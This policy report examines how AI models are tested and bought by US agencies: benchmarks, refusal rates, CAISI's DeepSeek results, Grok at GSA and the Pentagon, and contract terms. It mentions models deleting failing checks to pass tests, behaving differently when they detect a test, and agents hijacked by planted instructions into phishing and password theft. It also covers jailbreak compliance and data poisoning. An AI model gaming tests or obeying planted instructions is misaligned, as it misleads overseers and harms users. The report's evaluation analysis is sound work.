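A model may have seen a public benchmark's questions during training. Bean and colleagues consider this contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. They cite GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Scores were significantly lower on a new set of similar problems that other researchers wrote.

NIST's July 2026 evaluation platform reduces this risk by keeping its questions private, but it will at first focus on models that process images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

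Keeping a benchmark's questions private doesn't prevent every shortcut. A model with internet access may search for the answers, and one asked to repair a program may delete the checks that the program fails. Evaluators who look only at the final percentage would count both as successes.

#### Too little effort, or too much

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by improving the instructions or giving it more computing time. A low score may reflect a weak model or poor elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the US, the UK and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) warns that evaluators who try too little will underestimate the model, while those who keep adjusting their instructions on the same questions that produce the final score may overestimate it.

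As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping the rest for the final result. It also notes in its guidance that models may behave differently when something in a request suggests that it is a test, and that evaluators can't reliably detect this change in behavior.

#### A different version in use

The model that staff use may differ from the tested one in its safeguards, settings or hardware. The network advises evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and which company was running the model, because two suppliers can offer the same model with materially different capabilities. One supplier might store the model's internal numbers less precisely to save money, or limit how much text the model can read at once. An agency that buys through a cheaper supplier could get worse results than the published score suggests.

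In the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026, evaluators switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models used for comparison, although the public versions have them on, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Switching them off is a sensible way to compare underlying hacking ability, but the resulting scores do not measure how much help an ordinary customer could get from the American models.

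### No failures in 300 tests

A model can handle all 300 requests in a test correctly and still have a true failure rate above zero. A model that fails on average once in every 200 requests would have about a 22% chance of passing all 300.

When a model passes every test, statisticians ask how high its true failure rate could be before that result became very unlikely. If the rate is *p*, the chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*, and the chance of passing 300 independent tests is (1 − *p*)^300. This equals 5% when *p* ≈ 0.01, so passing all 300 tests gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. Dividing three by the number of tests passed without a failure gives nearly the same answer.

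A 1% failure rate can still produce many failures if the model receives enough requests. More than 1.3 million Defense Department staff had adopted GenAI.mil by May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). If each sent ten requests a day, an assumption for illustration, the system would receive 13 million requests a day, and a 1% failure rate would mean 130,000 failures a day.

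| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 130,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 13,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 130 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 13 |

The true number could be far lower than the figures in the last column, even zero, so those figures are not forecasts. But 300 clean tests do rule out, with reasonable confidence, a model that fails 5% of the time.

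The calculation also depends on the tests being independent. If evaluators wrote 30 requests and worded each one ten ways, a model that could handle the first wording would probably handle the other nine. In the worst case, the evaluators would learn about as much as from 30 tests, and the upper bound would be close to 10%.

Above all, the bound holds only if the tests resemble the requests that staff actually send. For example, 90% of requests might be for help with letters, which the model always handles well, and 10% for checking tables of figures, where it fails 5% of the time. It would then fail 65,000 times a day. But if all 300 test requests were about letters, it would pass every one. Running 3 million tests on letters would make the bound look tighter, but evaluators would still miss the failures on tables.

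Evaluators could build a representative set of requests by sampling real use at random and removing personal and secret details. This is difficult before a system launches, because there are no real requests yet and staff may change how they use the system as they learn what it can do. A random sample is also a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because a hostile user who finds one wording that defeats a safeguard can send it repeatedly, however rare it is among ordinary requests.

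#### Which failures, and how bad?

A failure rate doesn't show whether the failures are predictable. Two models might each read 90 of 100 forms correctly. If one always fails on the same ten handwritten forms, an agency can give handwritten forms to staff. If the other fails on a different ten each time, staff have to check every form.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with each task repeated five times. The same model often got different results on the same task under identical conditions, and a harmless change of wording could make it fail. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call their findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.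 Even so, an agency should be wary of assuming that a new model with a higher score will be more dependable.

An ordinary score also counts every failure equally, whether the system replied in the wrong format or deleted a database. The Princeton researchers therefore want evaluators to report the worst outcomes as well as the average. They also suggest that 90% accuracy may be enough for a tool whose work a person checks, but not for one that acts alone.

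The researchers were commenting on a draft guide to automated benchmarks that NIST released in January 2026 and does not appear to have finalized. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST hoped that better practices would inform procurement decisions, but acknowledged that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

### Why refusals need two rates

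A well-behaved model and a badly behaved one can have the same overall refusal rate. Suppose evaluators send both models the same 1,000 requests, of which 900 are legitimate and 100 are improper.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests refused | 10 of 900 (1.1%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Improper requests refused | 90 of 100 (90%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Overall refusal rate | 10% | 10% |

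Both models refuse 10% of requests, but Model A usually refuses improper requests and rarely refuses honest users, while Model B refuses both groups at the same rate. A buyer needs the first two rows of the table to tell the models apart.

A single target can also give a developer the wrong incentive. If a contract required an overall refusal rate below 2%, the maker of Model A could meet it by letting the model accept every improper request, which would lower the rate to 1%. The disputed phrase "minimal refusal rates" in the Pentagon's OpenAI paperwork has this weakness because it does not distinguish between the two kinds of refusal. A better requirement would set a maximum refusal rate for legitimate requests and a minimum for improper ones.

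The overall refusal rate also changes with the mix of requests. If evaluators tested Model A on 500 legitimate and 500 improper requests, it would refuse about 46% of them, even though the model itself was the same.

Even two rates are only as reliable as the labels on the requests. Everyone might agree that a terrorist's request for a nerve gas recipe is improper. But an identically worded request to rank buildings as targets may be legitimate from an authorised officer in a war and improper from the same officer acting outside orders. Evaluators have to assume that the officer does or doesn't have authority before they can mark the model's response as right or wrong.

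### What CAISI found about DeepSeek

CAISI's two main evaluations of the Chinese developer DeepSeek are among its most detailed public results, and both illustrate these problems.

#### The 2025 evaluation

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that when evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

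This is strong evidence of weaker safeguards against that technique, because the gap is far too large for small differences in the test to explain. But a model that refused every request would have scored a perfect 0%, and NIST's summary doesn't show how often the models refused legitimate requests.

CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than the leading American models. The summary does not give the underlying rates, which could be 12% and 1%, or 60% and 5%, and a buyer might react very differently to those two cases. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords in a simulated environment.

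Another finding was that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Here too the summary gives only the ratio, so a reader can't tell how common such answers were.

#### The 2026 evaluation

In April 2026, CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* concludes that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models. The table shows its scores beside those of two American models from the comparison.

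| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from part of the test) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (private) | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
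| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CAISI combined such results using item response theory, a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, then estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulty together. On CAISI's scale, each extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

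CAISI took several precautions that the international network would later recommend. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced the company's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that the model was running properly. It also kept computing budgets and supporting software consistent across models.

DeepSeek's model was five points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, whose questions are public, but 16 points behind on PortBench, which is private. The wider gap may be because DeepSeek trained its model on material related to the public test, or because the model is worse at rewriting programs in another programming language, which is what PortBench tests.

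The claim of an eight-month lag is less well supported than the individual scores. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, and the lag comes mainly from hacking, software and abstract reasoning. DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience. If CAISI had tested only mathematics and science, it would probably have reported a much shorter lag. The published margin of error, 28 points either way, does not account for the choice of subjects.

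The computing budget could also affect scores. CAISI limited how much text each model could process in the hacking and software tests, and an attacker who paid for more computing might get better results from the same model. CAISI noted that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and budgets.

The two evaluations also show how quickly results can go out of date. In 2025, CAISI found that a comparable American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best. Seven months later, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. A civil servant comparing prices in May 2026 could have reached the wrong conclusion by relying on the earlier report.

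### Questions a score can and can't answer

Benchmarks are good for comparing models on a defined task. An agency can use one to learn which of three models makes the fewest mistakes on the agency's own forms, or whether an update made a model worse. A safety evaluator can check whether a filter still blocks last month's jailbreaks.

A benchmark can prove that a model has a dangerous ability. If a model breaks into a realistic practice network even once, without cheating, it has shown that it can. Failure proves much less, because better elicitation, a bigger budget or a new tool might change the result. Officials should therefore have more confidence in a test that finds a dangerous ability than in one that doesn't.

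When a test is secret, like the hacking benchmark under Executive Order 14409, outsiders can't check any of these steps. If the tasks were too easy or a grader had a bug, only the agencies that built the test could notice.

NIST has begun drafting test methods that are closer to real use, including its November guidance on uplift studies. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes a four-stage method for organisations to build tests around their own goals. A hospital could use it to assess whether a model saves nurses time without causing medication errors. These methods could make tests more like the work itself, but they still measure how well a system does what its operator wants.

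Many oversight questions are about whether an operator should use a model for a particular purpose, which a benchmark score doesn't measure. Suppose a model translates Arabic phone calls with 95% accuracy. It would get the same score whether analysts used it on a foreign army's calls under a valid order or on American citizens' calls without one. In the second case, a more accurate model would do more harm because it would make the unlawful surveillance more effective.

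To find out who used the model, for what and under whose authority, an overseer would need different evidence: records of logins and requests, the orders that authorised the work, and the applicable contract terms. An inspector general could compare a sample of requests with those orders. If 40 of 1,000 requests had no valid authorisation, that would be a serious finding about the agency, even if the model had answered all 1,000 correctly.

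## Have test results changed what the government buys?

Test results have influenced some purchases, but no federal agency is publicly known to have permanently dropped an American frontier model because it failed a test. GSA tested xAI's Grok before arranging its sale to agencies in 2025. It later kept the model off USAi, reportedly over safety concerns, but left it on sale. The Pentagon bought Grok despite warnings from the NSA and its own staff. Government testers also found faults that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed, but no purchase is known to have depended on the fixes. Some results may have affected purchases in ways that remain secret.

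### Grok at GSA

At least four federal bodies assessed Grok between 2024 and early 2026. None has published its findings, so the table relies on officials' comments and leaks to journalists.

| When | Who assessed Grok | Reported finding | What buyers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2025 | CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office | Weak safeguards; training data hard to trace | Declined to use it |
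| November 2024 | NSA | Security concerns that Claude did not share | Some parts of the Pentagon avoided it |
| Summer 2025 | GSA's AI safety team | Grok 4 usable within the team's guidelines | GSA arranged a 42-cent price |
| By February 2026 | GSA's AI team | A broad tendency to comply with unsafe requests | GSA kept it off USAi but on sale |
| By February 2026 | The Pentagon's responsible AI team | Safety problems; doubts about ethics standards | The Pentagon cleared it for classified use |

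GSA's first delay followed a public scandal in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages on X. Wired reported that a planned GSA deal with xAI then fell through, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*.

The messages appeared after a change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The new instruction told Grok not to "shy away" from certain claims. In FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models*, Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, explained how his agency would test the effect of system prompts. Staff would run the model without a system prompt, then with a normal one, and then with a "negative" one. If Grok produced slurs only with the negative prompt, an agency could avoid much of the problem by controlling the prompt. If it produced them without a prompt,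 the problem would be in the model itself.

GSA's safety team tested Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the reported problems and looked for systematic bias. GSA's data office then decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines. On 25 September, GSA announced that agencies could buy Grok for 42 cents until March 2027.

This is the clearest known case of a federal safety test leading to a deal with a frontier developer. However, the account comes from an unnamed GSA official, and GSA does not appear to have published the results or the guidelines. The deal also covered Grok 4 Fast, a newer model that the official did not mention testing. GSA approves models in "families," so it may have treated the two as one.

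The tests may not have been the only influence. Particle.news' *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*, a summary of a Wired report, describes how Grok returned to federal sales listings while GSA staff were still red-teaming it (attacking it to find weaknesses).

GSA's later findings were worse. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), a GSA team told the agency's leaders that Grok's failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", and were not limited to rare cases. This finding applies to Grok without added safeguards. An agency might add filters that make the model safer, but it would then have to rely on them.

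GSA's head, Ed Forst, took concerns about Grok to the White House, and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, called xAI. The company replied that the government had a separate platform and that safety fixes were under way, according to Particle.news's *Pentagon Clears Musk’s Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*. It is unclear whether GSA tested that platform or checked the fixes.

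GSA did not apply the findings consistently. It kept Grok off USAi, the government's own platform for testing AI models. The Journal's sources said this was largely because of safety concerns, though officials told staff to display xAI's logo on the platform. But Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's purchasing arm, said the agency had followed its procedures and would keep Grok "on schedule", apparently meaning on its list of pre-negotiated contracts. Agencies could therefore buy Grok but could not first compare it with other models on USAi.

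### Grok at the Pentagon

During the Biden administration, CDAO declined to pursue any use of Grok. It had concerns about safeguards and data, and it thought xAI had done too little red-teaming of its own. In July 2025, under the Trump administration, the same office gave xAI an agreement worth up to $200 million. xAI had released newer models by then, so officials may have had good reason to change their minds, but they have not published a new assessment explaining the decision.

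Staff continued to object. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, led a team that sent memos about Grok's safety problems up the chain of command. He resigned in February 2026, partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought, according to the Journal's sources. People who had reviewed Grok for the government also said it had proved unusually vulnerable in recent tests to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on. For example, an enemy might plant false reports about troop movements so that the model repeats them to an analyst.

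Later that month, the Pentagon agreed to use Grok in classified systems, Axios reported in *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI had accepted the Pentagon's demand to allow all lawful uses of Grok. In a March letter published by her office (2026), Senator Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had tested Grok at all, and whether it had required xAI to fix the problems that GSA and the NSA had found. She also requested a copy of the agreement. The Pentagon does not appear to have answered publicly.

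The government has some legitimate reasons to buy a model with weak safeguards. Officials found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. A model that plays an enemy commander may need to suggest things that a more cautious model would refuse to discuss. That would justify using Grok for war games, but not necessarily for intelligence analysis, where poisoned data could do more harm.

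Grok and ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026. Vincent reported that the Pentagon's announcements indicated both had cleared Impact Level 5. This is the highest authorisation for cloud systems that hold sensitive unclassified data. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's approval followed months of security testing. Security tests can therefore delay a model's deployment. But like FedRAMP, Impact Level 5 covers the protection of data, not the quality of a model's answers.

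### Faults that companies fixed

Government testing has had clearer effects on products than on purchases. CAISI and its British counterpart found security weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and both companies made improvements. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI worked with the British institute from May to August 2025 on safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, models without safeguards, and access to its internal monitoring models. Anthropic gave American and British testers access to its models at several stages of development.

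Federal customers probably benefited, because a developer that strengthens a filter usually does so for many customers. GSA announced its $1 deals with both companies in August 2025, but nobody has reported that it waited for the fixes or saw the test results. The companies had their own reasons to make the changes, such as protecting their reputations and other customers.

These cases also suggest that test results can be useful even when the government doesn't threaten to cancel a contract. The testers had unusually deep access, and the companies had agreed to work with them. xAI had no announced agreement with CAISI until May 2026, so the government may have had fewer ways to get Grok's faults fixed before buying it.

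### DeepSeek and the GAO investigation

The government has banned some Chinese models that scored poorly in CAISI's tests, but the results do not appear to have caused the bans. Many agencies had banned DeepSeek by August 2025, a month before CAISI published its first evaluation of the company's models.

In December 2025, Congress banned DeepSeek at the Pentagon through section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. CAISI's findings may have strengthened support for the ban. But the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* shows that it also covers AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Chinese model with excellent test results would still need a waiver, which the defence secretary can grant for purposes such as research and counterterrorism.

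A more recent investigation found faults in models that the government already uses. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that in November 2026 GAO investigators got detailed plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GSA has negotiated prices with the developers of all four. No agency appears to have suspended use of any of the four in response, but only a few weeks had passed by early December.

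A suspension might also achieve little, because federal employees are not the most likely people to ask a chatbot for help with terrorism, and the public would still have access. The findings matter more as evidence that safeguards can fail, which an agency should consider before relying on those safeguards for other purposes.

### Who tests AI models at the Pentagon?

Several offices share the work:

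- CDAO buys models and has its own framework for testing AI.
- The developmental testing office, under the undersecretary for research and engineering, writes guidance on testing systems while engineers are still building them.
- The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of whether weapon systems work in realistic combat conditions.
- The armed services run many of the tests themselves.

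The Department of Defense's developmental testing office published a guidebook, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems*, in 2025. But on its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the office describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging".

CDAO may have a conflict of interest because it is responsible for both spreading AI through the military and testing it. DOT&E is more independent. Congress created it in 1983 after weapons failed in tests and in combat, and its director reports directly to the defence secretary and Congress. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop, in an article republished by the AI Now Institute, that independent assessment of companies' claims has always been a "core requirement" for military systems.

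In May 2025, less than two months before the four AI awards, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its workforce to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) put the previous total at 94. A letter from members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (August 2026), cites GAO figures showing that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The starting figures probably differ because one counts staff and the other authorised posts.

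The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173, which is still almost four for each of the 45 remaining staff, even if they all worked only on oversight. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle, sometimes in fields they did not know. The end of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

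Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant work, and former officials told Defense One that the cuts might not affect safety. The cuts' effect on tests of frontier models is also uncertain. DOT&E mainly oversees weapons, and it may never have planned to test an office chatbot. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the director lists AI among the technologies that testers must keep up with, but none of the chapters on department-wide programmes is devoted to a frontier model. Those chapters cover subjects such as the F-35 fighter and medical records.

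The cuts could matter more as the military builds these models into weapons and targeting systems. A model that summarises travel rules needs little combat testing, but if the same model helps choose targets, the whole system needs testing, including whether tired officers notice the model's mistakes.

The results have also become harder to find. By 31 July 2026, the Pentagon had removed DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website, according to the lawmakers' letter. The Pentagon called the removal a security measure. But on 17 August, POGO, a watchdog group, found that the Pentagon had removed only the links and the files were still on the site.

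### What Congress has required

The NDAA for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025, contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Many are meant to speed up adoption, but some require standards and assessments, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

Section 1533, the most relevant to testing, requires a "cross-functional team", with members from different parts of the Pentagon, to oversee the assessment of AI models. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives a deadline of June 2026 for the team and June 2027 for a department-wide framework. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and ethical principles. It is unclear whether the Pentagon set up the team on time.

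The framework will arrive almost two years after the first frontier awards, too late to guide them. It could still affect renewals, since the 2025 agreements with OpenAI and Google run until June and July 2027. Its effect on them will depend partly on whether officials can waive its standards. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo already created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute.

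Two other sections require reports:

- Under section 1512, the Pentagon had to review its policies on AI security and report by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*. The report does not appear to be public.
- Section 1535 creates a steering committee on the future of AI, which must analyse risks and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

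Congress also responded to the DOT&E cuts with Section 904, which requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. In their letter, the lawmakers argue that he has not done so.

Congress may add further requirements. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the next NDAA (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A separate bipartisan Senate bill would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Reporting would give officials more information, but contractors could ignore the voluntary guidance.

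### Contract terms that could link tests to decisions

A contract can specify what happens after a good or bad test result. The table shows four ways to do this and what is publicly known about their use in federal deals with frontier developers.

| Term | How it works | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria | The agency accepts the product only if it reaches a set standard | No published deal has a minimum test score |
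| Staged payment | The agency releases more money after each successful stage | The Pentagon first committed about $2 million of each $200 million ceiling, but no known test controls the rest |
| Suspension | The agency can stop using the model after a bad result | GSA's standard clause, since October 2026 |
| Retesting after an update | A new version must pass before it replaces the old one | GSA's clause requires notice of some changes; no known deal requires a retest |

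Suppose the Navy agrees to pay $4 million for a model that reads repair reports and identifies the broken part. It could pay $1 million at signing, another $1 million once the model gets at least 570 of 600 unseen reports right, and the rest in quarterly instalments while staff check 200 random answers a month. If more than 16 answers in a month's sample were wrong, the Navy could suspend the model until the vendor fixed it. Before any major update, the vendor would have to pass a test on 600 new reports.

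Under these terms, the vendor would know the standard in advance, and an official could ignore a bad result only by waiving or changing a written term. The terms would not improve the test itself.

Prototype agreements already provide one possible link between test results and purchases. The Pentagon can move to production without a new competition only if the prototype succeeds, and the parties could define success as a certain test score or simply as the delivery of a working product. The released pages of the 2025 agreements mention testing but do not show how the Pentagon will judge success.

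A fixed standard also has drawbacks. Models change so fast that a score agreed in January may be too easy to reach by June, and a small vendor may not bid if it could lose most of its payment over one bad test. Agencies that pay by usage under the new OneGov deals have no minimum purchase, so they can simply stop ordering. But that protects them only if someone tests the model and has the authority to act on the result.

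Retesting may be the hardest term to reconcile with current Pentagon policy. Hegseth wants the military to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. If a proper test took six weeks, officials would have to miss that target, start testing before release, or deploy the model before the test was finished.

### Hidden effects, or none?

Tests may affect purchases even though outsiders rarely hear of it. The NSA reviewed Grok in November 2024, and the Journal reported 15 months later that the review had deterred some Pentagon buyers. CAISI's unpublished results could have had similar effects. If a poor score led an agency to delay an order, for example, the public record might show only the eventual order.

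The Grok case is stronger evidence because reporters established that warnings reached senior officials and that the government still bought Grok. The warnings were therefore not decisive, but they could still have led to unpublished restrictions, such as a ban on staff using Grok for targeting.

Journalists' sources may also give a distorted picture, because officials who lose an argument over safety have more reason to contact a reporter than those who win. The public may therefore hear more about ignored warnings than about effective ones. Official statements probably have the opposite bias, because agencies like to present their testing as rigorous.

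Grok appeared in only three of more than 400 federal AI uses that Reuters reviewed for 2025, according to The American Bazaar. Some agencies may have avoided it because of test results, but there are other possible explanations. Grok reached GSA's discount programme later than its rivals, and Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, did not think it performed as well as Claude.

Sometimes a test result has no effect on a purchase because the buyer never receives it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommended that agencies collect lessons from AI purchases and apply them to later ones. If the NSA did not share its classified review with GSA, GSA might have cleared Grok in 2025 without knowing about the concerns.

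The Pentagon's treatment of Claude and Grok in early 2026 is the best available comparison. The NSA had found security concerns in Grok that it did not find in Claude, yet the Pentagon cleared Grok for classified use and excluded Anthropic over contract terms, not a published test failure. When Emil Michael defended replacing Claude in September, Vincent quoted him on users' preferences and Grok's speed, not on test results. In that decision, the Pentagon evidently cared more about whether a vendor would accept all lawful uses than about the NSA's finding. But the dispute was unusual, and officials may give test results more weight when choosing between vendors that have accepted the same terms.

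## Would more disclosure make these deals more accountable?

More disclosure would probably help, but only where someone can act on the information. After OpenAI published part of its Pentagon agreement in February 2026, public pressure led to changes in the surveillance terms within days, but outsiders still could not check how the military used the models. Research on ordinary procurement has found that publishing information before a contract is awarded can increase competition. The evidence for publishing it afterwards is weaker, and the main studies did not test whether publicity makes a government obey limits on use. Many reform proposals therefore combine disclosure with independent testing, incident records and legal limits.

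### Four steps from disclosure to accountability

Disclosure makes a deal accountable if it leads to four things:

1. Someone learns of a contract term or a test result.
2. They have enough information and expertise to judge it.
3. They can demand an answer from the people responsible.
4. They can impose a consequence, or persuade someone else to.

Suppose a contract lets an agency keep using a model that has failed a safety test. A reporter could find the clause, an engineer could explain how serious the failure is, a congressional committee could question the official in charge, and Congress could withhold money until the agency fixes the problem. But if the test results are secret, the engineer can't judge the failure and the committee has little to ask about.

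These deals can be held accountable without the public seeing everything. An inspector general can read classified records and report to Congress. Gretschko and Sanchez-Graells, in *Transparency in public procurement is necessary, but not for all to see*, accept that public contracts need close scrutiny but argue against opening everything to everyone. However, confidential scrutiny works only if the people with access are willing to use that access.

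### What publicity did to the OpenAI agreement

OpenAI announced its two extra surveillance clauses on 2 March, three days after reaching its deal for classified networks.

| Step | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Learn | OpenAI published selected clauses | The rest of the agreement |
| Judge | Critics questioned whether the clauses would prevent mass surveillance | Key definitions, the type of agreement and the dispute procedure |
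| Demand an answer | Sam Altman took questions on X; the Pentagon tried to reassure the public | Any right to an answer |
| Impose a consequence | Users boycotted OpenAI, and the parties agreed on new wording | Any penalty for misusing the models |

The biggest gain was that the new wording covers data the government buys. The original terms mentioned only "private information", which Axios reported would have left out location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. Axios' sources said that Altman approached Emil Michael to rework the contract.

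Tillipman attributes the change to a public backlash rather than formal legal review. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. The timing supports this explanation, and Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed its announcement.

The pressure fell mainly on OpenAI, which had customers and staff to lose. A contractor with few consumer products would have had less reason to respond. The Pentagon also may not have given up much. One official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If the Pentagon thought the amendment only confirmed what it already intended, the change may have clarified the limit without affecting what the military did.

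The critics made less progress on other points. Both new clauses concerned surveillance, so the published terms on autonomous weapons did not change. The parties had not formally signed the new language when Axios reported it, and the signed text does not appear to be public.

Readers also could not learn from the contract how the military used the models, and even a vendor may not know. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

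The dispute also drew attention in Congress, where Senator Adam Schiff was drafting a bill with limits on military AI by 11 March, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). Other senators followed. If one of their bills became law, it would achieve more than the amendment because it would apply to every vendor.

Publicity had less effect in September, when The Intercept revealed the disputed clause on "minimal refusal rates". The text was about seven months old by then, and outsiders could not tell whether it had ever been in force. In February, by contrast, OpenAI had published the terms itself, while the deal was new and the company was trying to win over its critics.

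### What studies of ordinary procurement found

#### Publishing before or after an award

*Lights on the shadows of public procurement* (Bauhr, Czibik and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 3.5 million European government contracts from 2006 to 2015. It measured how much information each buyer published and how often only one company bid in a competitive market. A single bid can signal corruption, but it can also have innocent causes, such as rivals being too busy.

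The researchers' summary, *Greater transparency in calls for tenders could save Europe billions* (Open Contracting Partnership, 2017), reports that each extra item of information published cut the share of contracts with only one bidder by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. For example, if 230 of every 1,000 contracts had one bidder, publishing one more item would reduce that to between 223 and 226.

Single-bid contracts cost 7.1% more on average. The researchers estimated that publishing five more items per contract would save €3.6 billion to €6.3 billion a year across the EU, or 0.14% to 0.25% of the cost of procurement. The estimate is rough because it assumes that a second bidder would remove the whole price difference.

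The benefit came from information in the call for tenders, such as a precise description of the product and the criteria for choosing the winner. Information published after the award, such as the winner's name and the final price, had no significant effect. The researchers attribute this to bidders having both the knowledge and the motive to use what they read. Openness before the award had a larger effect in regions where more people said they would vote for another party if their own were involved in a major corruption case.

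This result does not prove that publishing signed contracts is useless. Once a buyer has named the winner, it is too late for another company to bid, but publication might still help a journalist spot an inflated price or a broken promise, which the study did not measure.

#### Slovakia's publication rule

Since January 2011, Slovakia has required public bodies to publish their contracts online, and a contract generally takes effect only once it is public. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to make sure the public body publishes it.

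*Measuring the benefits of open contracting* (Adam, Fazekas and Tóth, 2020) compared similar Slovak contracts from the year before and the year after the rule began. It used a broad sample and a narrower one that left out contracts below the original publication threshold and those from buyers the law may have newly covered.

| Measure | Broad sample | Narrower sample |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with a single bidder | No significant change | Down 19 percentage points |
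| Average bids per contract | Up by one | Up by two |
| Use of procedures not open to all bidders | Down significantly | No significant change |
| Final price relative to the estimate | Down 1.9 percentage points | No significant change |

The researchers warned against crediting publication with the whole 19-point fall, because Slovakia also had a change of government, more electronic auctions and other new procurement rules around the same time.

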